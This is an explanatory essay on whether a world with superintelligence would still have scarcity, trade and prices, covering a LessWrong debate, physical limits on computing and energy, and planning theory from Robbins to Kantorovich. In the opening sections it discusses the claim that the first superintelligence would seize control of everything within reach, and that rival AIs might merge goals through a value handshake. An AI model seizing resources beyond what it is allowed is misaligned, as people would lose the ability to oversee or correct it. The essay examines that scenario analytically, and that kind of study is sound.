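# Would superintelligence have an economy? Scarcity, gradual takeoff and the number of powers

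## What is the disagreement about, and what counts as an economy?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people at nearly every task. Nobody has built it yet, and people who write about it disagree on whether a world with it would have an economy. Some hold that any being with limited resources, including a superintelligence, must decide how to use them, and that making such decisions is already an economy. Others expect the first superintelligence to take control of everything within reach and use it as it wants. They think it would have no use for prices or trade, because there would be nobody to trade with.

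The debate between the two positions took place on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the dangers of AI, in the weeks around the turn of 2025. A writer who posts as L Rudolf L had just published an essay there, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across most mental work.) L Rudolf L worried mainly about the position of ordinary people, because once AI can replace human labour, society has less incentive to care about humans, and those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge. L Rudolf L also expected money to survive, because prices carry information between parties who trade, and because even great abundance is finite, so someone has to divide it up. L Rudolf L allowed one exception, a single AI system that does all the economic planning.

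Another user, quila, expected the exception to happen. In the comments, quila asked why a strong superintelligence would coexist with an economy it could make obsolete. L Rudolf L granted that a lone planner would break the argument but thought it far from clear that the world would end up with one. Quila answered that the first superintelligent agent would control everything it could ever reach, and that smooth progress beforehand would not change this. If several did appear at once, quila expected a value handshake, an agreement by which AIs with different goals adopt one compromise goal instead of competing. The outcome would then be much the same as with a single agent.

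Quila then posted a separate note, puzzled that people on the forum had begun to imagine superintelligences living together in an economic ecosystem. Quila thought that only a year earlier, forum members would have seen this as a basic misunderstanding, because a superintelligence that shared human values would create utopia directly. Some readers blamed an influx of new members who had not read the older material. L Rudolf L responded to the argument itself.

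### The reply in five steps

The core of the reply ran to four sentences. Spelled out, it has five steps:

1. Resources are finite, even for a superintelligence. The universe has only so many atoms.
2. Finite resources have to be allocated. Atoms that go into one project are unavailable for another.
3. Deciding how to allocate them is already an economy.
4. If AI improves continuously, several independent powers could plausibly emerge.
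5. A group of sufficiently capable agents may itself be an agent, but that does not settle what happens to the people inside it.

Step 2 depends on scarcity. A resource is scarce when there is too little of it for all its worthwhile uses, so that one use excludes another. A resource can be finite without being scarce. The sea is finite, for example, but no one on a beach rations seawater. L Rudolf L therefore needs a premise about wants, as well as one about physics, to get from "only so many atoms" to "someone must choose".

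Step 4 uses several terms from the study of AI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In a continuous takeoff, each system is a modest advance on the one before, though progress can still be fast if the advances come every week. L Rudolf L understood continuous takeoff to be the consensus expectation in AI safety, and thought it favoured a multipolar outcome, a lasting state in which several independent powers control resources and none can overrule the rest. The opposite is a singleton, a single decision-maker with effective control over the whole world. In a December 2025 talk, *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge called the singleton picture "AI monotheism" and the multipolar one "AI polytheism".

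A singleton need not be a single mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term, counted a democratic world republic as a possible example, and such a republic could leave markets running. Quila meant something narrower, one agent with one set of goals that runs everything itself. That kind of singleton threatens the essay's argument about money, but a world government that only kept the peace and enforced contracts would fit L Rudolf L's case quite well.

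Step 5 is a concession. A group agent is a collective whose behaviour is best explained by its own goals and beliefs, much as people explain a company's conduct by its strategy rather than by the moods of its staff. A crowd of superintelligences that worked like that would be a single agent for most practical purposes. L Rudolf L saw strong reasons to think this might happen, but answered that the essay was about humans within the system. Those humans could still lose out, just as a company can act as one agent towards its competitors and still lay off half its workforce.

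The five steps do not form a single chain. The first three apply to any decision-maker with limited means, including one alone on an island. Step 4 is about how many decision-makers there are, and step 5 could partly undo step 4. How much L Rudolf L needs steps 4 and 5 depends on what "economy" means, and economists have disagreed about that since long before anyone applied the term to AI.

### Two meanings of "economy"

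In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), the British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of behaviour as a relationship between "ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Economists of the time commonly described their subject as the study of material welfare, which he thought was the wrong way to mark its boundaries. On his account, a person has an economic problem when, and only when, four conditions are met: they have several aims, the aims differ in importance, time and means are limited, and the means could serve more than one aim.

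That list doesn't include a market or a second person. Robbins's example was an isolated man who divides his time between production and leisure. He held that the theory of value applied to such a man, and to the executive of a communist society, just as it applied to people who buy and sell, though he admitted that it was less illuminating in the first two cases. In this allocation sense, an "economy" is any process for choosing among competing uses of scarce resources, even inside one mind.

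The American economist James Buchanan attacked this definition in "What Should Economists Do?", an address published in 1964. He objected that once the aims and the means are given, finding the best allocation is a calculation that an engineer or a mathematician can do. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, has a computing problem. Friday's arrival adds something new, because two people with their own purposes can gain by dealing with each other. Buchanan wanted economists to put markets and exchange at the centre of their subject. In this exchange sense, an "economy" is trade among separate parties who own and want different things.

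A small example shows how far apart the two senses are. Suppose one AI controls 100 units of energy and can use them for computing or for launching space probes. If it spends x units on computing, it has 100 − x left for probes, and its problem is to choose the x that makes

U(x, 100 − x)

as large as possible, where U measures how good each combination is by the AI's own standards. For Robbins this is economics. For Buchanan it is arithmetic, however hard the arithmetic may be.

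Suppose there are two AIs, each with its own goals and its own stock of energy and metal. The first would give up to three units of metal for one more unit of energy. The second would give up a unit of energy for anything above two units of metal. Both gain if they trade at 2.5 units of metal, so they have a reason to trade and a price to negotiate. If they pool their stocks and adopt one shared goal, metal may still move from one warehouse to the other, but there is no sale and no price. A singleton with one set of goals has no one to trade with, like Crusoe before he met Friday.

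The trade also requires that neither AI can simply take what the other has. One participant in the LessWrong discussion asked why a superintelligence would trade for a resource it could take. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a related doubt about L Rudolf L's thesis. He suggested that AI might overturn the existing order so thoroughly that normal property relations lose all meaning. In either case, exchange fails because ownership isn't secure, even though the energy and metal are as scarce as before.

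In the allocation sense, the claim in step 3 of the reply that deciding about scarce resources is an economy is true almost by definition. It holds for a multipolar world, a singleton and a hermit. Quila did not dispute it. When another commenter objected that some values could absorb any amount of matter, so not all of them could be fully satisfied, quila agreed but said the disagreement lay elsewhere. In quila's view, a benevolent superintelligence would weigh the competing claims and choose the best world available. Robbins would have recognised that as an economic decision, though quila did not call it one.

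If "economy" means exchange, step 3 is false as stated. Allocation becomes trade only if there are separate parties, so the step depends on the several powers of step 4, and those powers must not merge into one agent or agree to a value handshake. L Rudolf L's essay also needs this sense of the word, at least for the part about money. A superintelligence would have to choose what to do with its atoms even if nobody still earned wages, owned shares or paid rent. The reply's claim about the word "economy" is therefore easier to defend than its claim about money, which depends on the number of powers.

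Defining an economy as the allocation of scarce resources still supports a partial objection to quila. Saying that a superintelligence will create utopia leaves open who gets what when two good things compete for the same matter, and even a perfectly benevolent planner would have to choose. L Rudolf L raised roughly this point when he asked quila whether there was nothing to learn about such a future in advance except that a singleton is in charge and all is well. The worry about people applies to both kinds of economy, but for different reasons. Where several powers trade, people without useful labour have little to sell, while under a single planner they don't need to sell anything but depend entirely on what the planner wants for them.

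### What the two sides mean by "superintelligence"

The other key word, "superintelligence", caused as much trouble. Quila used it to mean something close to the most capable agent possible, setting aside quantities such as memory size. Quila explained that this standard concerned how well the agent thinks and learns, and did not require it to find the strictly best action every time. Later, quila relaxed the standard slightly, to an agent so near the limit that people could not tell the difference.

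In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a much higher bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) than others do. They require a system to outperform large organisations of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence should reliably beat that group, and do so perhaps ten times faster or more. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because a group with newer tools might build a superintelligence and hand it the problem.

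The same report also describes something nearer to quila's idea, and gives it a different name. The starting point is a measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who score an agent by how well it does across all tasks that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, and V is the agent's expected score on that task. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for much more than very complicated ones. The agent with the highest possible score is called Universal AI. No computer can run it, and real systems can only approach its score. Genewein and colleagues place ASI well above a single human on this scale and below Universal AI, and they stress that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They do not assume that it could cure ageing or use tiny robots to rearrange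 matter at will. Quila's superintelligence would be close to the limit of what a physical machine can achieve.

The difference between these definitions caused a misunderstanding in part of the LessWrong discussion. One commenter, who expected several superintelligences, described a future in which OpenAI has an AI that notably speeds up AI research in 2028 and has more or less automated it by 2030 or 2031. Competitors have such systems by 2031 or 2032, and superhuman AI arrives by 2035, when serious disruption of the economy begins. Quila replied that the story ended before any superintelligence had appeared. The commenter had meant AI that was very strongly superhuman but not necessarily optimal, and later conceded that their argument depended on this assumption more than they had realised.

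It is easy to imagine many superintelligences at once under the looser definition. A system that outdoes a large corporation may have rivals a few months behind that outdo a slightly smaller one, and none of them may be able to overrule the others. Under quila's stricter definition, rivals that are merely superhuman look far more vulnerable. But even this definition only describes how capable an agent is, so two near-perfect agents could exist side by side. To conclude that there would be a singleton, quila must also claim that the first such agent would arrive early enough and act quickly enough to prevent a second.

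Counting superintelligences may not be simple either. Genewein and colleagues allow a single one to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, and they set their threshold at the level of large expert groups partly to avoid defining where an individual ends and a collective begins. They speculate that societies of such systems might be super-collectives of near-identical members that share what they learn and cooperate to an extreme degree, or shifting populations of very different specialists and generalists, organised by competition in something like a market. They do not say which they expect.

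## Would anything still be scarce?

The universe has a finite number of atoms, but whether they would be scarce depends as much on what superintelligences, and any people living alongside them, would want as on physics.

### Wants that stop and wants that do not

Suppose two parties share 100 units of energy and each wants exactly 20. The other 60 units have no use, so energy is finite but not scarce, and its shadow price (how much better the best achievable result becomes with one more unit) is zero. Now suppose an AI joins them that wants to compute as many digits of pi as it can. It could use all 100 units, so every unit the first two parties use leaves the AI able to compute fewer digits. One party with unlimited wants has made energy scarce for all three, even though the first two want no more than before.

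This holds only if the third AI can claim the energy, whether by offering something in return, by taking it by force, or because a planner cares about its wishes. If it is powerless and nobody cares about pi, there is still energy to spare. In a multipolar world each power can claim resources by definition, so scarcity becomes more likely as the number of powers grows. If each of ten powers had an independent one-in-ten chance of having an insatiable goal, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and AIs built in similar ways would probably be more alike than this calculation assumes.

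Goals that can be fully satisfied may also be rarer than they look. A goal is satiable only if, past some point, more resources add nothing. Diminishing returns don't guarantee such a point. If x units of energy are worth x/(1 + x) to an agent, the total never reaches 1, but every extra unit adds something. Uncertainty can also remove that point. Suppose an AI must keep one painting safe for a million years. One good vault might be enough, but a second vault, a telescope to watch for asteroids and a reserve of fuel would each slightly raise the chance of success. An AI that maximises this chance can therefore always use more matter. An AI will stop only if its goal requires just a high enough chance of success.

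Quila conceded that unlimited wants cannot all be met, but trusted a benevolent superintelligence to weigh them against everything else. This answer deals with other people's wants but leaves open what the superintelligence itself counts as a better world. If it counts every additional happy life as an improvement, its own goal can never be fully met, and each galaxy has competing uses even if nobody else asks for anything. If it cares only about how well a fixed number of people live, it might eventually run out of worthwhile things to do with matter.

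### How much energy there is, and what it can buy

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13. If ten billion people shared the Sun's whole output equally, each would have about 1,900 times as much power as all of humanity uses today. That would seem to be enough to meet any ordinary human want.

A mind that wants to compute needs to know how much computation each joule will buy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

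E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher calls rough, uses this to estimate a ceiling on the energy efficiency of AI hardware. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A simple arithmetic operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it discards 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to cover intermediate steps. The ceiling is then 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly three million times the 10^13 or so that chips managed at the time. Most of that improvement would need a new kind of hardware, since Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency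 of CMOS Microprocessors* that the present type of chip could improve only another 50 to 1,000 times.

Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes a study that estimated a much larger gap, with today's chips using about 50 quintillion times Landauer's minimum energy for each token, the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The study calculated that minimum by treating a token as 12 bits and multiplying by the energy needed to erase one bit. This leaves out the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to choose the token, so Forethought's figure of three million is the better guide to how far hardware could improve.

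At Forethought's ceiling on computing efficiency, the Sun's entire output would power about 10^46 operations a second. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, so the Sun could power about 10^22 lifetimes of learning every second. The AI that computes pi would still use all of that computation, and would use more if it had it.

Such an AI could do more computing with the same energy by working somewhere colder, because Landauer's minimum is proportional to temperature. At 30 kelvin, the minimum energy for each erasure is a tenth of what it is at 300. But a surface at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat per square metre, so the computer would need a radiator a thousand times larger to get rid of the heat from the same number of erasures, and far more material to build it.

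Reversible computing would make a bigger difference. Landauer's minimum applies to operations that destroy information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it can compute with far less heat per step than the minimum for an erasure. Forethought therefore treats its hardware ceiling as one that reversible computers might exceed.

An agent that used reversible computing to solve its heat problem would probably run short of memory or time instead. A reversible machine has to store its intermediate results or take time to undo them, and it usually has to run more slowly to waste less energy. Correcting random errors means discarding information, which again releases the minimum heat set by Landauer's principle. Memory also requires matter. Genewein and colleagues list further limits on any superintelligence, including Bremermann's limit on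 the speed of computation, about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram, and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region of given size and energy can hold. They also include the time it takes to build things and to run experiments that no simulation can replace. Reversible computing would not ease these limits or reduce the energy needed to launch a probe.

### How long growth could last

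The Sun's output is about 1.9 × 10^13 times present human energy use, a gap of about 44 doublings. If energy use grew 3% a year, it would double about every 23 years and match the Sun's output in about 1,000 years. If it doubled every year, it would take about 44 years.

The limits on Earth are much closer. Forethought estimates that solar power collected on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, which is fewer than 12 doublings. The 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* identifies waste heat as the hardest limit on Earth. If machines produce more heat than the planet can radiate into space, the Earth warms until people and animals can no longer live on it. This matters most for fusion or for power beamed down from orbit, because sunlight that falls on a desert warms the planet whether or not a solar panel catches it. Both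 limits would give industry a reason to move into space.

An economy can also grow by getting more out of each joule, so a limit on energy does not by itself limit output. Forethought accounts for this by estimating effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it. Better software might multiply it by 10^12, better chips by 10^6, and more chips powered by the whole Sun by 10^14. The software figure is the least certain, because it depends on guesses about how efficiently a mind could learn if it weren't limited to what evolution could build from cells. Together the three gains come to about 106 doublings.

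| Ceiling | Growth factor | Doublings | Years at 3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power collected on Earth | 3,000 | 12 | 270 | 12 |
| The Sun's whole output | 2 × 10^13 | 44 | 1,000 | 44 |
| AI's effective compute, using the whole Sun | 10^32 | 106 | 2,500 | 106 |

Even an error of a million-fold in the last row would move the date by only 20 doublings.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tentatively estimate that, with abundant AI labour and present physical technology, robots building robots could at first double their number about once a year. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Eventually, they suggest, the number could double in days or weeks, as fruit fly populations do in good conditions. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings until each took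 a week, 44 doublings would take a little over six years. This calculation ignores the time needed to move material around the solar system, and energy may not double whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar think energy would be the final limit. Shortages of particular minerals should not stop growth permanently, because capable machines can be made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen, as the human body is.

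Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how fast a civilisation can gain resources. After t years of expansion, it can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so it doubles each time t grows by 26%. After 1,000 years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, so it eventually outpaces the growth of the sphere. The Milky Way emits about as much light as a few tens of billions of Suns, which is about 35 doublings of the Sun's output. If its energy use grew by 3% a year, a civilisation that already used all of the Sun's output would need the whole galaxy's in about 800 years, but light takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

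Even the slower, cubic growth eventually ends, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away so fast that nothing leaving now could ever reach them. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord put the boundary at about 16.5 billion light-years, a radius that includes some 20 billion galaxies. The reachable region loses roughly one part in five billion of its volume each year. Signals take so long to cross such distances that local decisions would have an advantage, but all the decision-makers together would still have a fixed stock of matter.

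Genewein and colleagues expect runaway growth in any finite system to bend into an S-shaped curve, often long before it reaches a hard limit. While supply doubles every year, an agent with an insatiable goal can wait for the next doubling if it misses out on a resource. Once growth stops, every joule that goes to one use is lost to the others for good, so competition for resources could become more intense after the boom than during it.

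### What is scarce for AI today

In late 2026, AI companies are short of chips and of places with enough power to run them. These shortages have little to do with the output of the Sun. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of data and reports by the AI research group Epoch AI. That is well under 1% of human energy use.

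The supply of computing power for AI is growing very quickly. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, slower than the roughly sixfold growth that Epoch AI reports for 2023. The power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put global AI computing capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. One Taiwanese foundry makes most of the AI chips in American data centres.

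The chips are also doing more work. In November, Li (2026) reported in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* that raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks step by step, had grown 4.6-fold.

None of this has ended the shortage. Earlier in the year, Sevilla found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Sevilla expected the most capable models to become more expensive to use, while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones that would soon match the frontier models of the day. Demand still exceeded supply according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in mid-November. The companies' budgets fit this account. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10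 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

These figures describe people and companies buying a useful service, so we can't infer from them what a superintelligence would want. They do suggest that cheaper AI work isn't enough to bring abundance. AI work has become far cheaper, but buyers have found so many new uses for it that they need more chips than before. More factories could relieve the present shortage, unlike a shortage of matter or starlight.

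### Goods that more output cannot multiply

Some goods stay scarce no matter how many factories there are. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods, because their value depends on how a person's position compares with other people's. He compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. If a thousand people compete to be the richest, only one can succeed, and making them all ten times richer doesn't change their ranking. John Maynard Keynes had made a similar distinction in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He thought society might soon satisfy the needs people feel regardless of what their neighbours have, but that the desire to be above others might be insatiable.

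Particular places and objects would still be scarce because some people would want the original rather than a copy. A superintelligence could build a million copies of a house by a lake, including the view, but there would still be only one original. People's attention would also be scarce. AI could supply endless conversation and perhaps excellent friendship, but a mother who wants to hear from her son is competing for his waking hours with everyone else who wants them. If minds could run on computers, one person might have many copies and therefore much more attention to give. Whether a call from one of her son's copies would satisfy the mother would depend on what she wanted from the call.

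People can soften this kind of scarcity by competing at different things. A town with one chess club has one champion, but a town with a hundred clubs for different games can have a hundred, as long as the champions don't care whose game ranks higher. Positional goods also matter only to agents that care about position. An AI that wants only to compute pi has no interest in being ahead of its neighbours, and a lone agent has nobody to compete with. Positional goods therefore guarantee some scarcity in a world that still has people like us, or AIs with similar tastes, but we can infer little from them about how AIs would divide up the galaxies.

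### Is a post-scarcity world possible?

People often describe the best outcome of advanced AI as "post-scarcity". In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander used the term for a hopeful scenario in which benevolent superintelligences let the rich enjoy their relative status for a generation or two while gradually bringing abundance to everyone, though he was not optimistic about it. Even in this scenario, status is separate from the goods that become abundant.

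Nick Bostrom makes a similar exception in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems. His post-scarcity world has plenty of almost everything, but not of positional goods. Post-scarcity here means an end to material want, which is compatible with scarcity in Robbins's sense. Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by looking at production. AGI could make reasoning, design and eventually much physical work abundant, while energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure, human attention and trusted institutions might all remain limited. An abundant digital good could then be immensely useful and cost almost nothing, while a scarce input could be expensive even if it did more harm than good.

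Housing shows how scarcity can move from buildings to land. Suppose a house costs $400,000, with $250,000 for the building and $150,000 for the land. If robots could put up the building for almost nothing, the buyer would still pay for the land. Other buyers would also have $250,000 to spare, and some would offer it for the best sites. Houses would no longer be scarce, but a good site might cost more than before, and its owner would collect the difference.

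A more radical way to end scarcity would be to change what people want. Bostrom also considers a "plastic" world, in which people can reshape their own minds, so someone tormented by never being first could stop caring about it. This works for wants that people would be glad to lose. The AI that computes pi has no such reason to agree to the change, because by its present standard a version of itself content with a thousand digits would be a failure. Someone would have to overpower it or build it differently from the start.

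The strongest case for a true post-scarcity world therefore assumes a stable population of people whose wants can be satisfied, and no insatiable power competing with those people. Ten billion of them could share the Sun without rationing energy, and quila's benevolent superintelligence might well arrange this. But energy would stay plentiful only if population growth were limited. At today's energy use per person, the Sun could support about 1.5 × 10^23 people, which is about 44 doublings from ten billion. Human families would take many centuries to reach that number, but digital minds that could copy themselves once a day, with enough hardware to run on, would take about six weeks. Someone would therefore have to decide who may make copies.

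## Would a single planner still use prices?

Suppose again that a single planner has 100 units of energy to divide between computing and launching space probes. The planner values x units used for computing at 12√x, and y units used for probes at 16√y. Because of the square roots, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The planner wants to maximize the total, 12√x + 16√y.

### A price without a market

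At the best split, a little more energy must add the same value in either use. If it added more in computing, the planner could do better by moving energy there from the probes. Extra energy adds value at a rate of 6/√x per unit in computing and 8/√y in probes. With 100 units to share, these rates are equal only when computing gets 36 units and the probes get 64. Both rates are then 1, and computing is worth 72 and the probes 128, for a total of 200.

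This common rate is the shadow price of energy. The best total for E units is 20√E, which is 200 for 100 units and about 201 for 101, so giving the planner one more unit does add about 1. With 25 units the shadow price would be 2, and with 400 it would be 0.5.

The usual way to find such numbers comes from the eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. Instead of imposing the limit directly, the planner imagines paying a charge, λ, for each unit it uses, and maximises

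12√x + 16√y − λ(x + y)

For any λ, the best quantities are x = 36/λ² and y = 64/λ², which add up to 100/λ². The total is exactly 100 only when the charge λ is 1. λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and here it is the shadow price.

A planner could find the best split without calculating λ, for example by trying every possibility. The shadow price would still exist, because it is a property of the problem, and knowing it lets the planner judge a new project without redoing the whole plan. If the project needs five units of energy and would be worth 4, the planner can reject it, since taking five units from computing and probes would reduce the value they produce by slightly more than 5.

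The planner can also use the price to divide up the work. Suppose it puts a manager, either a person or a program, in charge of each project, and each manager knows only the value of their own project. The planner announces a price, and each manager requests the amount of the resource that maximises the project's value minus its cost.

| Announced price | Request for computing | Request for probes | Total |
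|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 56.25 | 100 | 156.25 |
| 1.00 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 23.04 | 40.96 | 64 |

At a price of 1, the managers request exactly the amounts in the best plan, though neither knows anything about the other's project. A planner that doesn't know the right price can search for it. Suppose it starts at 0.8 and raises the price by 0.001 for each unit requested beyond the 100 available. The next three prices are about 0.856, 0.893 and 0.918, and later prices keep rising towards 1.

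So far the price is only a calculating tool, and nobody has to pay it. That changes if the managers care more about their own projects than about the total. Suppose the computing manager claims that computing is worth 24√x, twice its true value, and the planner believes it. Computing then gets about 69 units, and the true total falls from 200 to about 189. If the manager had to pay for the energy from a budget that could buy other things, the false claim would push the price up to 1.44, and the payment would equal the entire benefit computing got from the energy. Real payments therefore discourage exaggeration, but they are unnecessary when every manager shares the planner's goal.

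### Prices from a plywood factory

The idea that a plan contains its own prices came from the Soviet Union. In 1937, engineers from the Plywood Trust asked the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to schedule eight machines that peeled five kinds of wood to produce as much as possible in fixed proportions. He presented his solution in 1939. The English translation, *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (Kantorovich, 1960), gives a simpler example, a workshop whose seven machines make two parts that go together in pairs. The workshop makes 77 pairs a day if every machine makes equal numbers of both parts, but 86 if each machine concentrates on the part it is relatively better at, with no extra machines or labour.

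Kantorovich's method gives each product a number, which he called a resolving multiplier, and adjusts these numbers until the machines produce the right mix. Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990) illustrates the method with two machines and two kinds of wood, here called birch and pine. In a day, the old machine can peel 10 units of either wood, and the new one can peel 20 units of birch or 40 of pine. The factory needs equal amounts of both. In the best plan, the old machine peels only birch and the new one spends half the day on each wood, which yields 20 units of each.

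The problem is stated without money, but suppose each unit of birch is worth 2 to the factory and each unit of pine is worth 1. The old machine then produces wood worth 20 if it peels birch and only 10 if it peels pine, so its operator chooses birch. The new machine produces wood worth 40 either way, so its operator can make whatever mix is needed. If both woods were worth 1, the new machine's operator would peel only pine, and the factory could make at most 10 matched pairs. Gardner writes that an optimal plan is "inseparable from its prices", even when the planners wrote it entirely in quantities.

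This is an example of linear programming, the search for the best plan when the goal and the limits are all simple weighted sums. Each such problem has a companion, called its dual, in which the unknowns are prices. In the factory, the original problem is to make as many matched pairs as possible. The dual problem is to find the prices for birch and pine that minimize the total value of the two machines' days. The two prices must add up to 1, so that a pair is worth 1, and each machine's day is valued at the most it could produce at those prices.

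With birch at 2/3 and pine at 1/3, the old machine's day is worth 6⅔ pairs and the new machine's day 13⅓. The total is 20, the same as the best plan produces. With both woods at 1/2, the total would be 25. Any choice of prices gives a ceiling on what the factory can make, and the best plan reaches the lowest such ceiling. A planner who has both the plan and the prices can therefore prove that no other schedule would produce more. Even a planner entirely alone could use prices this way. Kantorovich had not found the general theorem, which David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published in 1951.

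Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics with Kantorovich, thought this kind of theory should come before any choice between markets and planning. His Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), lists the conditions that prices must meet under an optimal plan. Every process in use breaks even, no available process would make a profit, no price is negative, and anything left over has a price of zero. The last condition covers resources that are finite but not scarce. Koopmans added that perfect competition and perfect planning would both allocate resources efficiently in theory, but that neither occurs in reality.

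In his own lecture the same day, *Mathematics in Economics*, Kantorovich (1975) explained why practice was harder. Officials judged factories by the actual prices in force, so one branch of industry that switched to his valuations would clash with its neighbours. People also needed a personal reason to report correct and complete information. Gardner recounts that a Leningrad plant that built railway carriages used Kantorovich's method to cut its scrap metal by half. Steel plants in the region had been using that scrap, and the Party summoned Kantorovich to answer for sabotage. The method had been applied to only one factory, so it treated the scrap as waste. A planner for the whole economy would have to count the metal's use in both carriages and steelmaking, and whether anyone could plan on that scale is a separate question.

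### The same energy with two owners

Now suppose there is no planner, and two owners each hold 50 of the 100 units of energy. One cares only about computing and the other only about probes. They can pay each other in some other good, and each counts one unit of payment as one unit of value.

Without trade, the computing owner's energy is worth 84.85 and the probe owner's 113.14. At a price of 1, the computing owner wants to keep 36 units and sell 14, and the probe owner wants to buy 14. After the sale, the computing owner has 72 from computing plus the payment of 14, for a gain of about 1.15. The probe owner has 128 from probes minus the 14 paid, for a gain of about 0.86. Computing ends up with 36 units and probes with 64, as under the planner, but the starting shares now determine who benefits.

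| Units owned at the start (computing owner / probe owner) | Final use (computing / probes) | Computing owner ends with | Probe owner ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 36 / 64 | 136 | 64 |
| 50 / 50 | 36 / 64 | 86 | 114 |
| 0 / 100 | 36 / 64 | 36 | 164 |

A planner who cared only about the total would have no preference among the rows, since each adds up to 200, but the owners would. The final use is the same in every row because both owners always value the payment equally. If a poor owner needed the payment more than a rich one did, the starting shares would also affect how much energy went to each project.

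### When markets match the planner

Economists have two general results about this, called the welfare theorems. Both concern Pareto efficiency: an arrangement is Pareto-efficient if no change could benefit one party without harming another. According to the first theorem, competitive trade leads to a Pareto-efficient result. According to the second, trade can produce any Pareto-efficient result if someone first redistributes what people own. Neither theorem guarantees a fair result. Every row of the table is Pareto-efficient, and so is a world in which one owner has nearly everything and billions of people have almost nothing, if any improvement for them would leave that owner worse off.

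The first theorem assumes that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade everything they care about, including future deliveries and insurance against bad luck. If the probe owner needed energy next year and couldn't buy it in advance, the sale of 14 units might never happen, and the total would stay at 198.

It also assumes that there are no externalities, effects on other people that no price covers. Suppose waste heat from each unit used for computing does 0.2 worth of damage to the probes, and nobody can charge for it. The owners would still put 36 units into computing and 64 into probes, and the total would be 192.8 after subtracting the damage. A single planner would count the damage, move about eight units from computing to probes and reach 193.7. It could get the same result through prices by charging about 1.14 per unit for computing and about 0.94 for probes.

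Competition may be the least realistic assumption when there are only a few powers. Both theorems assume that everyone takes the price as given. But if the computing owner is the only seller and can insist on a price, it does better by charging 1.03. The probe owner then buys about 10 units instead of 14. The seller ends with 86.22 instead of 86 and the buyer with 113.64 instead of 114, so the total falls from 200 to 199.86. The loss is small in this example, and a single planner would avoid it because it would gain nothing by raising a price it pays to itself.

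The second theorem also needs convexity, which roughly means that a mixture of two workable plans is workable and that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes. Large indivisible projects break this condition. If the probes are replaced with a telescope that needs exactly 64 units and is worth 56 when complete and nothing otherwise, the best plan is to build it. The total is then 72 + 56 = 128, compared with 120 if computing gets everything. But at a price of 1, the telescope costs 64, more than it is worth. At 0.875 it breaks even, but the computing owner then wants 47 units, and 47 + 64 is more than the 100 available. No single price leads both owners to the best plan, but a planner can find it by comparing 128 with 120. Koopmans regarded increasing returns, where larger-scale production is more efficient, as the main limit of his theory, because they undermine competition and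 make good plans much harder to calculate.

### The second theorem after AGI

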